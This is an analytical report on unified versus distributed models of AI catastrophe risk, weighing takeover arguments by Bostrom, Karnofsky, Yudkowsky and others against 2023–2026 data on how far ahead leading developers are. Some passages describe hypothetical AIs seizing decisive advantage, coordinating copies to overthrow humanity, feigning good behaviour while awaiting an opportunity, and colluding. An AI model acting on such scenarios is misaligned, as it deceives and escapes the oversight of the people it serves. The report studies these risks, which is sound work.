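# What the frontier AI field of 2023–2026 shows about unified and distributed models of AI risk

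## What are the unified and distributed models of AI risk?

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe differ in how many powerful actors they involve. In the unipolar, or unified, model of AI risk, one AI system, or one project with its AI systems, comes to dominate all others. In the multipolar, or distributed, model, many AI systems with different developers, owners or aims shape the outcome, and they can cause harm by competing or fighting even if none of them wins. In these two names, "model" means a line of argument, but elsewhere in this report it means a trained AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude.

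In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate the difference between the two models with a race among power-seeking AI systems on their way to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any human actor's. In the unipolar version, one system is the first to become capable of attacking every potential rival. A rival might one day block its plans, so it has a reason to attack early. A second system, in another laboratory, is some way behind and still working on its defences when the attack comes. The first system disables it permanently, and nobody can overrule the winner after that. If the winner's aims are bad for people, no other system is left to help them.

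The multipolar version starts the same way, but the second system finishes its defence in time, as do a third and a fourth, so none can remove the others. They trade, form coalitions and sometimes go to war. In the worst case, the war continues with no winner and humans die as bystanders, even if no system wants them dead.

Which version comes true depends, in the simplest form of the paper's model, on three lengths of time. Let A be the time the first system needs to plan and carry out an attack, D the time the second needs to build a defence, and L the lag, the time by which the second trails the first. The outcome is unipolar exactly when

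A < L + D

With average values of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence (the unit doesn't matter), Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that a unipolar outcome is almost certain. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, its probability drops to about 0.003. But if a defence takes longer to build than an attack, the first system wins even when the lag is very short.

The winner could also be a human organisation that controls its AI. In one story from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a nuclear-armed state secretly develops superintelligence and uses its lead to establish hegemony.

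### Decisive advantage and the singleton

This literature often uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in capability large enough to overcome all opposition. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a more specific test, requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make.

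The holder of such an advantage might then set up a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

A project could hold the advantage and never form a singleton. A singleton can also form without any AI pulling far ahead of the others. Under Bostrom's definition, a democratic world republic could be one, and so could a world whose advanced cultures had all converged on the same basic values. A singleton may contain a huge variety of people and groups who pursue their own ends, as a liberal state does. The unipolar model of AI risk concerns a narrower case, in which one AI system or project becomes dominant and stays dominant.

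People disagree about whether one power would be worse than many. Bostrom argues that a good singleton could stop arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers may fail to solve. He worries that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a state goes bad today, others can overtake it, intervene, or take in the people who leave, but none of these remedies would work inside a bad singleton.

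Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favor having many superintelligences over having one. Suppose each new superintelligence has a ten percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. With one dominant system, everything depends on that ten percent chance, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be aligned, which may be enough to bargain with. They grant that frequent war among the systems could reverse this conclusion. The argument also depends on each system's chance of being aligned being independent of the others'. If the same training methods put the same flaw into all of them, having a thousand systems is no safer than having one.

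"Polarity" has another use that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sorts risks by whether the harm traces back to one agent or to interactions among several, with no single agent as the cause. Chin classifies chemical and biological weapons as "single-agent" because the typical case is one malicious actor with one capable AI tool, but nobody in that case comes to dominate the world. The number of agents that cause a harm can therefore differ from the number that hold power afterwards.

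### How many AIs?

A company might run a million instances of one model for thousands of customers. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the text and files it is working from). A principal is the person, company or state whose instructions and interests an AI system serves; here the customers are the principals that matter. This is one AI if we count developers or models, a million if we count instances, and thousands if we count the separate interests at work.

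All four answers are correct, but an argument goes wrong if it starts with one count and finishes with another. Grace gives the standard example, in which the instances of an AI could together be worth more than all human effort and still hold no strategic advantage, because different parties control them. The company's model may be used everywhere, but thousands of customers use it for different purposes, some of which conflict. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, provides for a Claude instance that negotiates for one person against another Claude instance working for someone else. That negotiation involves one developer, one model, two instances and two principals with opposing aims.

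(Anthropic's own use of "principal" is a little wider than the example needs. It covers Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products, with trust descending in roughly that order. So even a customer's instance answers to more than the customer.)

If the company drops its customers and puts the same million instances to work on its own projects, the count becomes one, one, a million, and one. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company. The software is the same, but the arrangement looks far more like the single project of the unipolar scenario. It may still have layers. Anthropic describes instances that act as orchestrators and send instructions to subagents, which are other instances that do parts of the job. The orchestrator serves as the subagents' operator or user. Whether the company really directs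 all these instances is a question of fact, and the count doesn't settle it.

The company might instead publish its model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. This makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, stresses that nobody can contain them after release and that others can retrain them to get round the built-in safeguards. There is still one original developer, but every modified version adds another model, and nobody knows how many instances are running or for whom. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the official open-source definition.

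Real companies are more complicated than the example, mostly because they have more than one model. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models from four American companies between January and 18 November 2026: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta.

The right unit to count depends on the claim. Who leads a race is a question about developers. A flaw built in by training belongs to a model, and all million of its instances share it. Whether copies act together is a question about instances, and whether they work for conflicting ends is mostly a question about principals. Evidence at one level can leave questions at the others unanswered. For example, if five developers were equally advanced, that would not show whether the million instances at any one of them behave like many separate agents or like one.

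### The developers in late 2026

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all released new flagships between 9 and 17 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which has merged with SpaceX, also build their own models. In China, Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu all released new models that month, as Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) reported, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-placed Chinese model on the web-development ranking in JRJ's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Measurement is needed to establish how many of these companies are near-peers, meaning that their best model is at most a few months behind the leader's. Companies in both countries release both open-weight and closed models. All eight November releases on TecAdmin's list are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, but Baidu published the weights of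 a cheaper model, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* noted, and Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026) records an open-weight model from Amazon. On 1 September, Mozilla found that the four best models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public scorecard, were closed and the next four were open.

### What an observation can show

A field with this many developers looks like a point for the multipolar model. How large a point depends on a comparison. An observation favours one model over another only as far as that model made the observation likelier. In the notation of probability theory, where P(E | M) is the probability of seeing E if M is true:

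odds after = odds before × P(E | multipolar) / P(E | unipolar)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the observation favors neither model, however striking it is.

To use invented numbers, suppose the multipolar model implies a 0.9 probability of near-parity in 2026, with several developers within a few months of each other. Near-parity in 2026 is also quite likely, say 0.7, under a version of the unipolar model in which one project breaks away only later, when AI is much stronger than it is today. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. Someone who began with 50 percent confidence in the multipolar model should move to about 56 percent, and someone who began at 25 percent should move to 30.

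The 0.7 has support beyond its use in rescuing the unipolar model. Grace, summarising Bostrom, writes that if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Suppose the second project always trails by three months. If capability (on some scale) doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.2. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 8. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, finds it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion, with AI systems speeding up the research that improves them, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In the attack-and-defence race above, a fast enough attack also makes the lag irrelevant.

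Near-parity in 2026 counts more heavily against other versions of the unipolar model. If a version predicted that one project would leave all others behind by 2025, near-parity might have a probability of 0.1 under it. The likelihood ratio would then be 9, which would turn even odds into 90 percent against that version. How strongly near-parity counts against the unipolar model therefore depends on the version. A version that would have fitted any observation gains no support from fitting this one.

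In the first set of invented numbers, near-parity had a probability of 0.7 on the unipolar model and 0.9 on the other, so a clear breakaway, which nobody has observed, had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Seeing a breakaway would have shifted the odds towards the unipolar model by a factor of 3, while seeing near-parity shifts them the other way by a factor of about 1.3.

The weak evidence also accumulates slowly. Multiplying the factor of 1.3 across three years of near-parity gives a little over 2, but this is valid only if each year is an independent test. If the breakaway is due in the 2030s, a close race in 2024 already makes a close race in 2025 very likely under both models, so the second year adds almost no evidence.

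## What does each model assume, and what should we see if it is right?

To compute a likelihood ratio, we need to know how probable an observation is under each model, and neither model is a single theory. Writers who fear one dominant AI reach that fear by different routes, and writers who expect many AIs disagree about whether to be relieved. Six assumptions cover most of what they rely on or deny:

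- Lead: one project gets far ahead of all others.
- Compounding: a lead grows by itself, because AI does the research that builds better AI.
- Unity: many instances act, or fail, as if they were one agent.
- Divergence: systems from different developers or states pursue different ends.
- Balance: other developers, states or AI systems can detect and stop a dangerous one.
- Competition: rivalry and interaction cause harm even if no single system is dominant or hostile.

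No author needs all six, so an observation can ruin one argument and leave its neighbour untouched.

### How a small lead could grow

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a detailed argument for the lead assumption. He writes the speed at which an AI improves as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. The effort comes from the system, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. At first, people supply nearly all of it. The crossover is the point at which the system contributes more than the other two combined. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort going into the next.

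In one of Bostrom's illustrations, an AI doubles in capability every 18 months before the crossover and becomes easier to improve as it becomes more capable. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and the AI becomes a thousand times more capable within 18 months of the crossover. On this curve, a leader that stays three months ahead of its rival is about 12 percent more capable before the crossover, and about 120 times as capable when it completes its thousandfold gain. Bostrom doesn't claim the real curve looks like this, and he grants that nobody knows its shape.

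Eliezer Yudkowsky made the compounding assumption central in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. ("Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff.) Yudkowsky thought a technology could help improve itself without producing an explosion. Chip engineers use computers, for example, but he guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work on ten-year-old machines, the doubling time for chip power would rise only from 18 months to about 19. To illustrate a strong feedback loop, he used a scenario he called unrealistic, in which the engineers were themselves software running on the chips. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and the whole series would finish within three years unless physical limits stopped it.

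His Intel test also works for AI laboratories. It would measure how much a laboratory's researchers slow down without the newest models. If they slow down by a few percent, then compounding is weak, however much code the models write.

In *Two draft papers*, on a mailing list in 2006, Hanson doubted that a lone AI could outrun everyone else. He argued that it would need a far better way of producing knowledge and would also have to share that knowledge internally much more easily than with outsiders. People already have some of this advantage in internal sharing, since it is easier to use an idea yourself than to explain it to someone else. Most innovation still comes from shared ideas, because one person innovates so slowly compared with the whole economy. The AI's advantage in internal sharing would therefore have to be enormous.

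Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quantified a similar objection in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. One reader replied that the team needn't outproduce the world if it could beat the world's armies. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. But he thought the team could win another way if AI research suddenly became the most important resource, because a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then end up with 90 percent.

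The 10,000 also depends on the billion. By the same reasoning, a project with a hundred billion dollars needs only a 100-fold jump.

### One AI in many copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers, even if none were smarter than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is over a thousand times Google's staff and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, so their numbers would keep growing.

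Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons to other essays. His argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption of unity. He considers the objection that AIs in the hands of many companies and governments would hold each other in check, and replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. This reply works only if AIs from different companies side with each other. If each company's copies stay loyal to that company, its rivals' copies are part of humanity's defence.

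He expects the years before a takeover to be mostly quiet. He predicts that AIs will spread through the economy and behave well while they wait for an opportunity, and that scattered incidents won't persuade people to stop using them. A world with harmless but occasionally faulty AIs would look much the same, so quiet years are weak evidence for or against his view.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Rodriguez quotes, comes close to combining the two models of risk. He says that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top AI models, about ten minds decide almost everything. His argument assumes that the copies of each AI model are unified, but it doesn't require one company to be ahead.

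Yudkowsky's more recent argument doesn't depend on there being a leader either. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would be fatal. They apply this to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*), so ten equally advanced developers would mean ten chances for it to happen. A review in Lawfare objects that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The balance assumption matters most for the last question, because rivals and governments could use those years to prepare a defence.

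### Harm without a winner

Multipolar arguments for catastrophe need a cause of harm other than conquest. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents fail in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, while conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between AI sellers that are supposed to compete on price. Only conflict requires divergent goals, and collusion looks more like unity. They also warn that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network, and that similar agents may fail together.

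*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known of the gradual scenarios, which don't require anyone to attack anyone else. In Jedlička's summary (*Why do we need social singularity*, 2026), AI replaces human labour, then much of human decision-making in business. AI-generated content changes the culture, and the state comes to depend on an AI bureaucracy that works efficiently without democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the process eventually becomes effectively irreversible.

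Expecting many AIs doesn't mean expecting harm, though. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services as a world of AI services that each deliver a result for a given task. Some of those tasks are building new services, so AI speeds up AI research across a whole ecosystem, without a single superintelligent agent. In the 2008 debate, Hanson disputed confident claims that evolved creatures would fight terrible wars over the solar system. He thought they would have to be rather sure that a conflict was the last one before they treated its spoils as worth any gamble.

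In the table, "yes" means the assumption must be true for the argument to work, "no" means it must be false, and a dash means the argument works either way.

| Argument | Lead | Compounding | Unity | Divergence | Balance | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | yes, by the end of the takeoff | yes | helps the leader keep secrets | – | no | – |
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | yes | yes | – | – | no | – |
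| Yudkowsky and Soares | – | – | – | – | no | – |
| Karnofsky | – | – | yes | no | no | – |
| Hanson; Christiano in 2014 | no | not inside one project | – | – | – | – |
| Drexler's services | no | only across the whole field | no | – | – | – |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | – | – | – | – | no, nobody reverses the drift | yes |
| Hammond and colleagues | – | – | only for collusion | only for conflict | – | yes |
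| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, on why many AIs are safer | no | – | no | yes | yes | only if ruinous war is rare |

We can use these assumptions to work out what we should see before any takeover if each model is right. The entries describe typical versions of the models, and some authors in the first table would reject one or two entries.

| Assumption | Expected on the unipolar model | Expected on the multipolar model |
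|---|---|---|
| Lead | Near-parity is possible until AI does most of the research, and then one developer pulls away | Gaps stay small even after AI does most of the research |
| Compounding | The developer with the best AI researchers improves faster than the others | Rivals gain about as much from AI research, or copy the results |
| Unity | Copies put a common aim above their separate tasks, or share a dangerous flaw | Copies stick to their own principals' tasks, even against each other |
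| Divergence | Differences between developers' systems are shallow, or stop mattering once one wins | Systems serve ends that really do conflict |
| Balance | Outsiders notice a dangerous system late, or can't stop it | Rivals and governments contain failures in the safer versions, and don't in the harmful ones |
| Competition | Rivalry mainly affects who gets there first | Harm grows with the number of rivals or interactions, with no villain behind it |

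The amount of warning could also differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* contrasts a slow takeoff, in which people can test AIs slightly below human level and get governments involved, with a fast one that gives little notice. In the slow version, ordinary political and economic competition mostly decides the outcome, and no single actor is in control. A slow takeoff therefore fits the multipolar model well, but it doesn't guarantee a multipolar outcome.

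### Why parity today doesn't refute the unipolar model

AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases the usual objection to a single winner roughly as follows. Sudden jumps in technology are rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Growth will be continuous, trade and theft will spread it, and coalitions will form against the leader. The essay argues that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage without a sudden jump.

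Bostrom had already allowed for a close race. He looked at six strategically important technologies of the twentieth century and found that the leading superpower was ahead of the other by one to sixty months. He also described a takeoff in which the leader starts six months ahead. Both projects need nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month twelve, three months before its rival reaches even the crossover. Both projects are in takeoff for the six months before the leader finishes, and an observer might well call it a race.

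Grace added in the discussion of her summary that, before the crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world's work, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace. On this version of the unipolar model, we should expect near-parity before AI automates research.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model seems to contradict Bostrom here, because in it the length of the takeoff has no effect on who wins. They assume that the takeoff takes equally long for every system, so its length doesn't change the time lag between them. Their model could represent Bostrom's widening capability gap only as a shorter attack time for the leader or a longer defence time for its rival.

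Near-parity weakens the version in which one project makes a private discovery and leaves the field behind while humans still do the AI research. Yudkowsky has since conceded that the AI of the 2010s scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. If AI comes to do most of the research and the gap between developers still doesn't widen, that would cast serious doubt on the compounding assumption behind the surviving versions.

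### Are many AIs safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively say yes. They argue that a large population of AI systems will probably contain some aligned ones, and that people might keep some influence even if most systems are unaligned, much as small states do by joining coalitions. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds reasons to fear a single project. The project's owners could lock in their values permanently, and the power at stake would attract the most ruthless people inside the organisation. Rival powers that saw a takeover coming might also start a war to prevent it, using the weapons they already have.

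The same essay admits that many AIs could give many more people access to biological and cyber weapons that threaten civilisation, and that takeover attempts might never stop. It claims only that multipolar futures deserve more attention than they get.

Hammond and colleagues claim that aligning each AI with its own principal doesn't prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge, citing a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger among their sources. For example, two states could each have a perfectly loyal AI and still go to war. Counting aligned systems, as in the ten percent thought experiment, misses this problem.

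A little algebra shows how much the disagreement depends on two numbers. Let p be the chance that any one AI is aligned with humanity, and w the chance that conflict among many AIs ruins us anyway. Suppose, generously, that a large population always contains enough aligned systems to protect us from everything except such a conflict. One dominant AI is then safe with probability p, and many AIs are safe with probability 1 − w. Having many is safer when

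w < 1 − p

If p is 10 percent, having many AIs is safer as long as the chance of ruinous conflict, w, is below 90 percent, but if p is 95 percent, w has to be below 5 percent. So the case for having many AIs gets weaker as we get better at alignment, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein could be right at one value of p and wrong at another. Critch and Krueger argue that even p = 1 doesn't make w zero.

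Critch has also worked on lowering w. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes research by him and others on programs that can read each other's code. If a program can verify how another will respond, the two may cooperate where uncertainty would otherwise stop them. The number of real AI systems may matter less than how often they will be able to check each other like this and whether their owners will allow it.

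### Would people put up with it?

The gradual scenarios face a different objection. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone fights back, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance in the past. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against frontier AI, attempts to poison training data, and the demands of striking screenwriters. He also doubts that the United States, China and the European Union, with such different institutions, would all drift to the same outcome.

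People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause a social rupture before the AI arrives, and he calls this a "social singularity".

Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* can reply that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. Jedlička notes that the paper assumes this, but he considers it a thin treatment of conflict. His own examples aren't encouraging, though, since he grants that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Earlier rebels also had leverage that later ones may lack, because employers needed workers and rulers needed soldiers. As Kokotajlo said in the interview with Rodriguez, "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". And if the competition assumption holds, a country that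 gave in to its protesters might lose ground to one that didn't.

This reply works much better for late resistance than for early resistance. While companies and governments still depend on human work, strikes and votes can change how they use AI, and a law passed in those years might stay in force after people lose that leverage. The gradual scenarios can therefore happen only if opposition stays too weak or too divided to prevent them until that dependence ends. Jedlička accepts that current protests aren't large enough to halt the spread of AI, but he thinks they may grow.

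## How far ahead is the leading developer?

To test the lead assumption, we need to compare models from different developers. We can't use a single benchmark to rank the best models once they all score near 100 percent. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks (more than fifty by mid-2026) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. If C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve, then

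expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model rated 150 should score 50 percent and a model rated 155 should score 73 percent, which is a clear difference. Models rated 175 and 180 should score 99.3 and 99.8 percent, which is too close to tell them apart, so comparing them requires harder benchmarks.

Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, which it can do because many models have taken the same tests. It then fixes the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

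### Who has held the record

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and stayed on top for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI found that no later model had lasted longer than the 98 days of OpenAI's o1. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top position and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 also has 17 new record-holders, but only nine of them moved the lead to another company. The other eight were OpenAI models overtaking older OpenAI models. Going by release dates, OpenAI had the best public model on about 72 percent of the days between the release of Claude 3 Opus and the date of the table. Anthropic had it on 23 percent and Google on 5 percent. OpenAI led without a break for seven months, from April to November 2025, with four different models.

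So one company has usually been in front since 2023, and the question is by how much.

### Turning points into months

If we know how fast the best score rises, we can convert a gap in points into a gap in time:

months behind = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, a pace at which a developer 2 points behind the leader is 1.6 months behind. A later estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 gives 1.7 months. In 2023, the best score was rising by only 6 to 8 points a year. The best rival to GPT-4 in August of that year was about 5 points behind, which meant a lag of eight to ten months. In 2026, the same gap would mean a lag of only a little over four months.

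The table applies the rate of 14 points a year to each large American developer's best public model on 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Best model | Score (90% interval) | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.4 | 4.6 |
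| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Release dates give a similar answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August, and OpenAI had passed its score with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, a little over five months earlier. On these figures OpenAI and Anthropic are near-peers, Google is a borderline case, and xAI and Meta are about half a year behind. (Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI put the recent lag of open-weight models at four.)

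The largest gaps closed faster than this conversion implies. When o1 came out in December 2024, it was 7.5 points above the best model from any other company, a lead of more than six months at 14 points a year. Google passed it after 98 days. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro opened a gap of 5.8 points, or about five months, and in the September table Anthropic's Fable 5 passed it after 47 days. A new release is always compared with models that rivals finished some time ago, so a leader looks furthest ahead on the day it releases a model.

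### How far to trust the scores

The 90 percent interval for Fable 5 is more than six points wide, equivalent to more than five months of progress, and it covers nearly all of GPT-5.5 Pro's interval. Some of the error probably affects both models similarly, so we may know the difference between them more precisely than either score. Even so, a gap of 0.8 points is too small to show which company was ahead.

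Epoch has changed the order of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro more than once. In June it had Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160, as ProPakistani reported. GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 0.3 in the table behind Epoch's count of record-holders, and by September Fable 5 was ahead again. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of both Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (2026), but behind both on 1 September. Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change even if its own results stay the same. In early July alone it added seven benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

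Models with similar overall scores can also differ widely in particular skills. Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 (the ordinary version, not Pro) scored about 75, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). On ECI the same two models are less than 4 points apart. A small overall gap therefore doesn't rule out a large lead in a skill that could prove decisive, such as breaking into computers or doing AI research.

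The September table predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so we need other scores for the autumn. In November, Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65, PYMNTS reported. We can't compare that score with older ones because the index has been revised. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* (2026), but only 60 in July, after the index went from ten tests to nine. An earlier revision, which The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* (2026) described in January, cut the top score from 73 to 50.

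The ranking of the three companies in November also depended on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on a long coding benchmark, ahead of Astra with 65.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 61.2. On a benchmark of business workflows, Carbon led with 53.9, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4 and Astra with 41.4. Google had therefore caught up with the other two since the summer, at least on tests of this kind.

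Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Daily Sabah, *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, 2026). This agrees with Epoch's figures for the top two or three developers. But Amodei had an interest in describing the race as close, because he was arguing that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model was a substantial concession, and a delay matters more in a closer race. (At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points.) He also knows much more about what Anthropic has in-house than about what OpenAI and Google have.

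### Why has nobody pulled away?

In *AI #162*, a weekly roundup from spring 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed what he called "persistent model parity". He began with the technology investor Sriram Krishnan's comparison to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister first ran one in 1954, John Landy followed 46 days later, and several other runners did it within two years. They only needed to know that it was possible, and didn't need a new technique from Bannister. Mowshowitz thinks some of this happens in AI, but he also lists more direct causes: secrets leak, engineers change employers, companies study each other's outputs or train on them (distillation), and everyone's computing power grows at once.

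The best test of whether methods spread is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024. By late January 2025, both Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had reasoning models on Epoch's list, and Anthropic followed in February. Mowshowitz says several companies could see the core idea once they knew o1 existed. The invention therefore gave OpenAI about four months alone and six months in the lead. This is strong evidence against the version of the unipolar model in which a private discovery leaves everyone else behind, at least for discoveries that a company sells to the public.

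Staff moves explain why companies resemble each other better than they explain when one catches up with another. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) called the similarity between Claude and GPT hardly surprising. But they founded Anthropic in 2021, and it didn't lead Epoch's index until 2024. If experienced people were enough, we might have expected it to catch up sooner. A lack of money probably contributed to the delay, since Anthropic began as the smallest and least well-funded frontier company.

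Some of Anthropic's large backers also fund or compete with its rivals. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) noted that Amazon and Google had invested in the company, and Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in early 2026. A supplier that profits from several competitors has little reason to let one of them run out of money. This helps explain why the second and third developers keep competing. It doesn't explain why they are so close to the first, because Meta and xAI also have plenty of money and have fallen further behind.

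Similar computing power is the weakest of these explanations. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train Grok 4 in 2025 and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which came out a month later. GPT-5 scored about three points higher with less than a seventh of the computation. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, and neither would include all the experiments behind the final training run. But unless the estimates are badly wrong, the two companies used very different amounts of computation.

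The timing of releases also affects how close the race looks. Google took first place with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later. Developing a frontier model from scratch takes longer than that, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before Google's release. Mowshowitz notes that a company that has fallen behind is tempted to release early and to improve its scores at the expense of longer-term work. Doing either makes the race look closer than it is.

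He suspects that this is true of the field in general. He thinks models differ much more in usefulness than in benchmark scores, and that a one-year lag, which used to be half a development cycle, is now several cycles. He thought Google's models scored well but were rather behind in practice, and he predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would increase their lead unless Google started to catch up. Gemini 4's scores suggest that it has, but they are not conclusive, because he doubted that such scores measure usefulness. A comparison of how much more work people get done with one company's model than with another's would be better evidence. If he is right about usefulness, parity on ECI is weaker evidence against the lead assumption than the table above suggests.

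### What the developers haven't released

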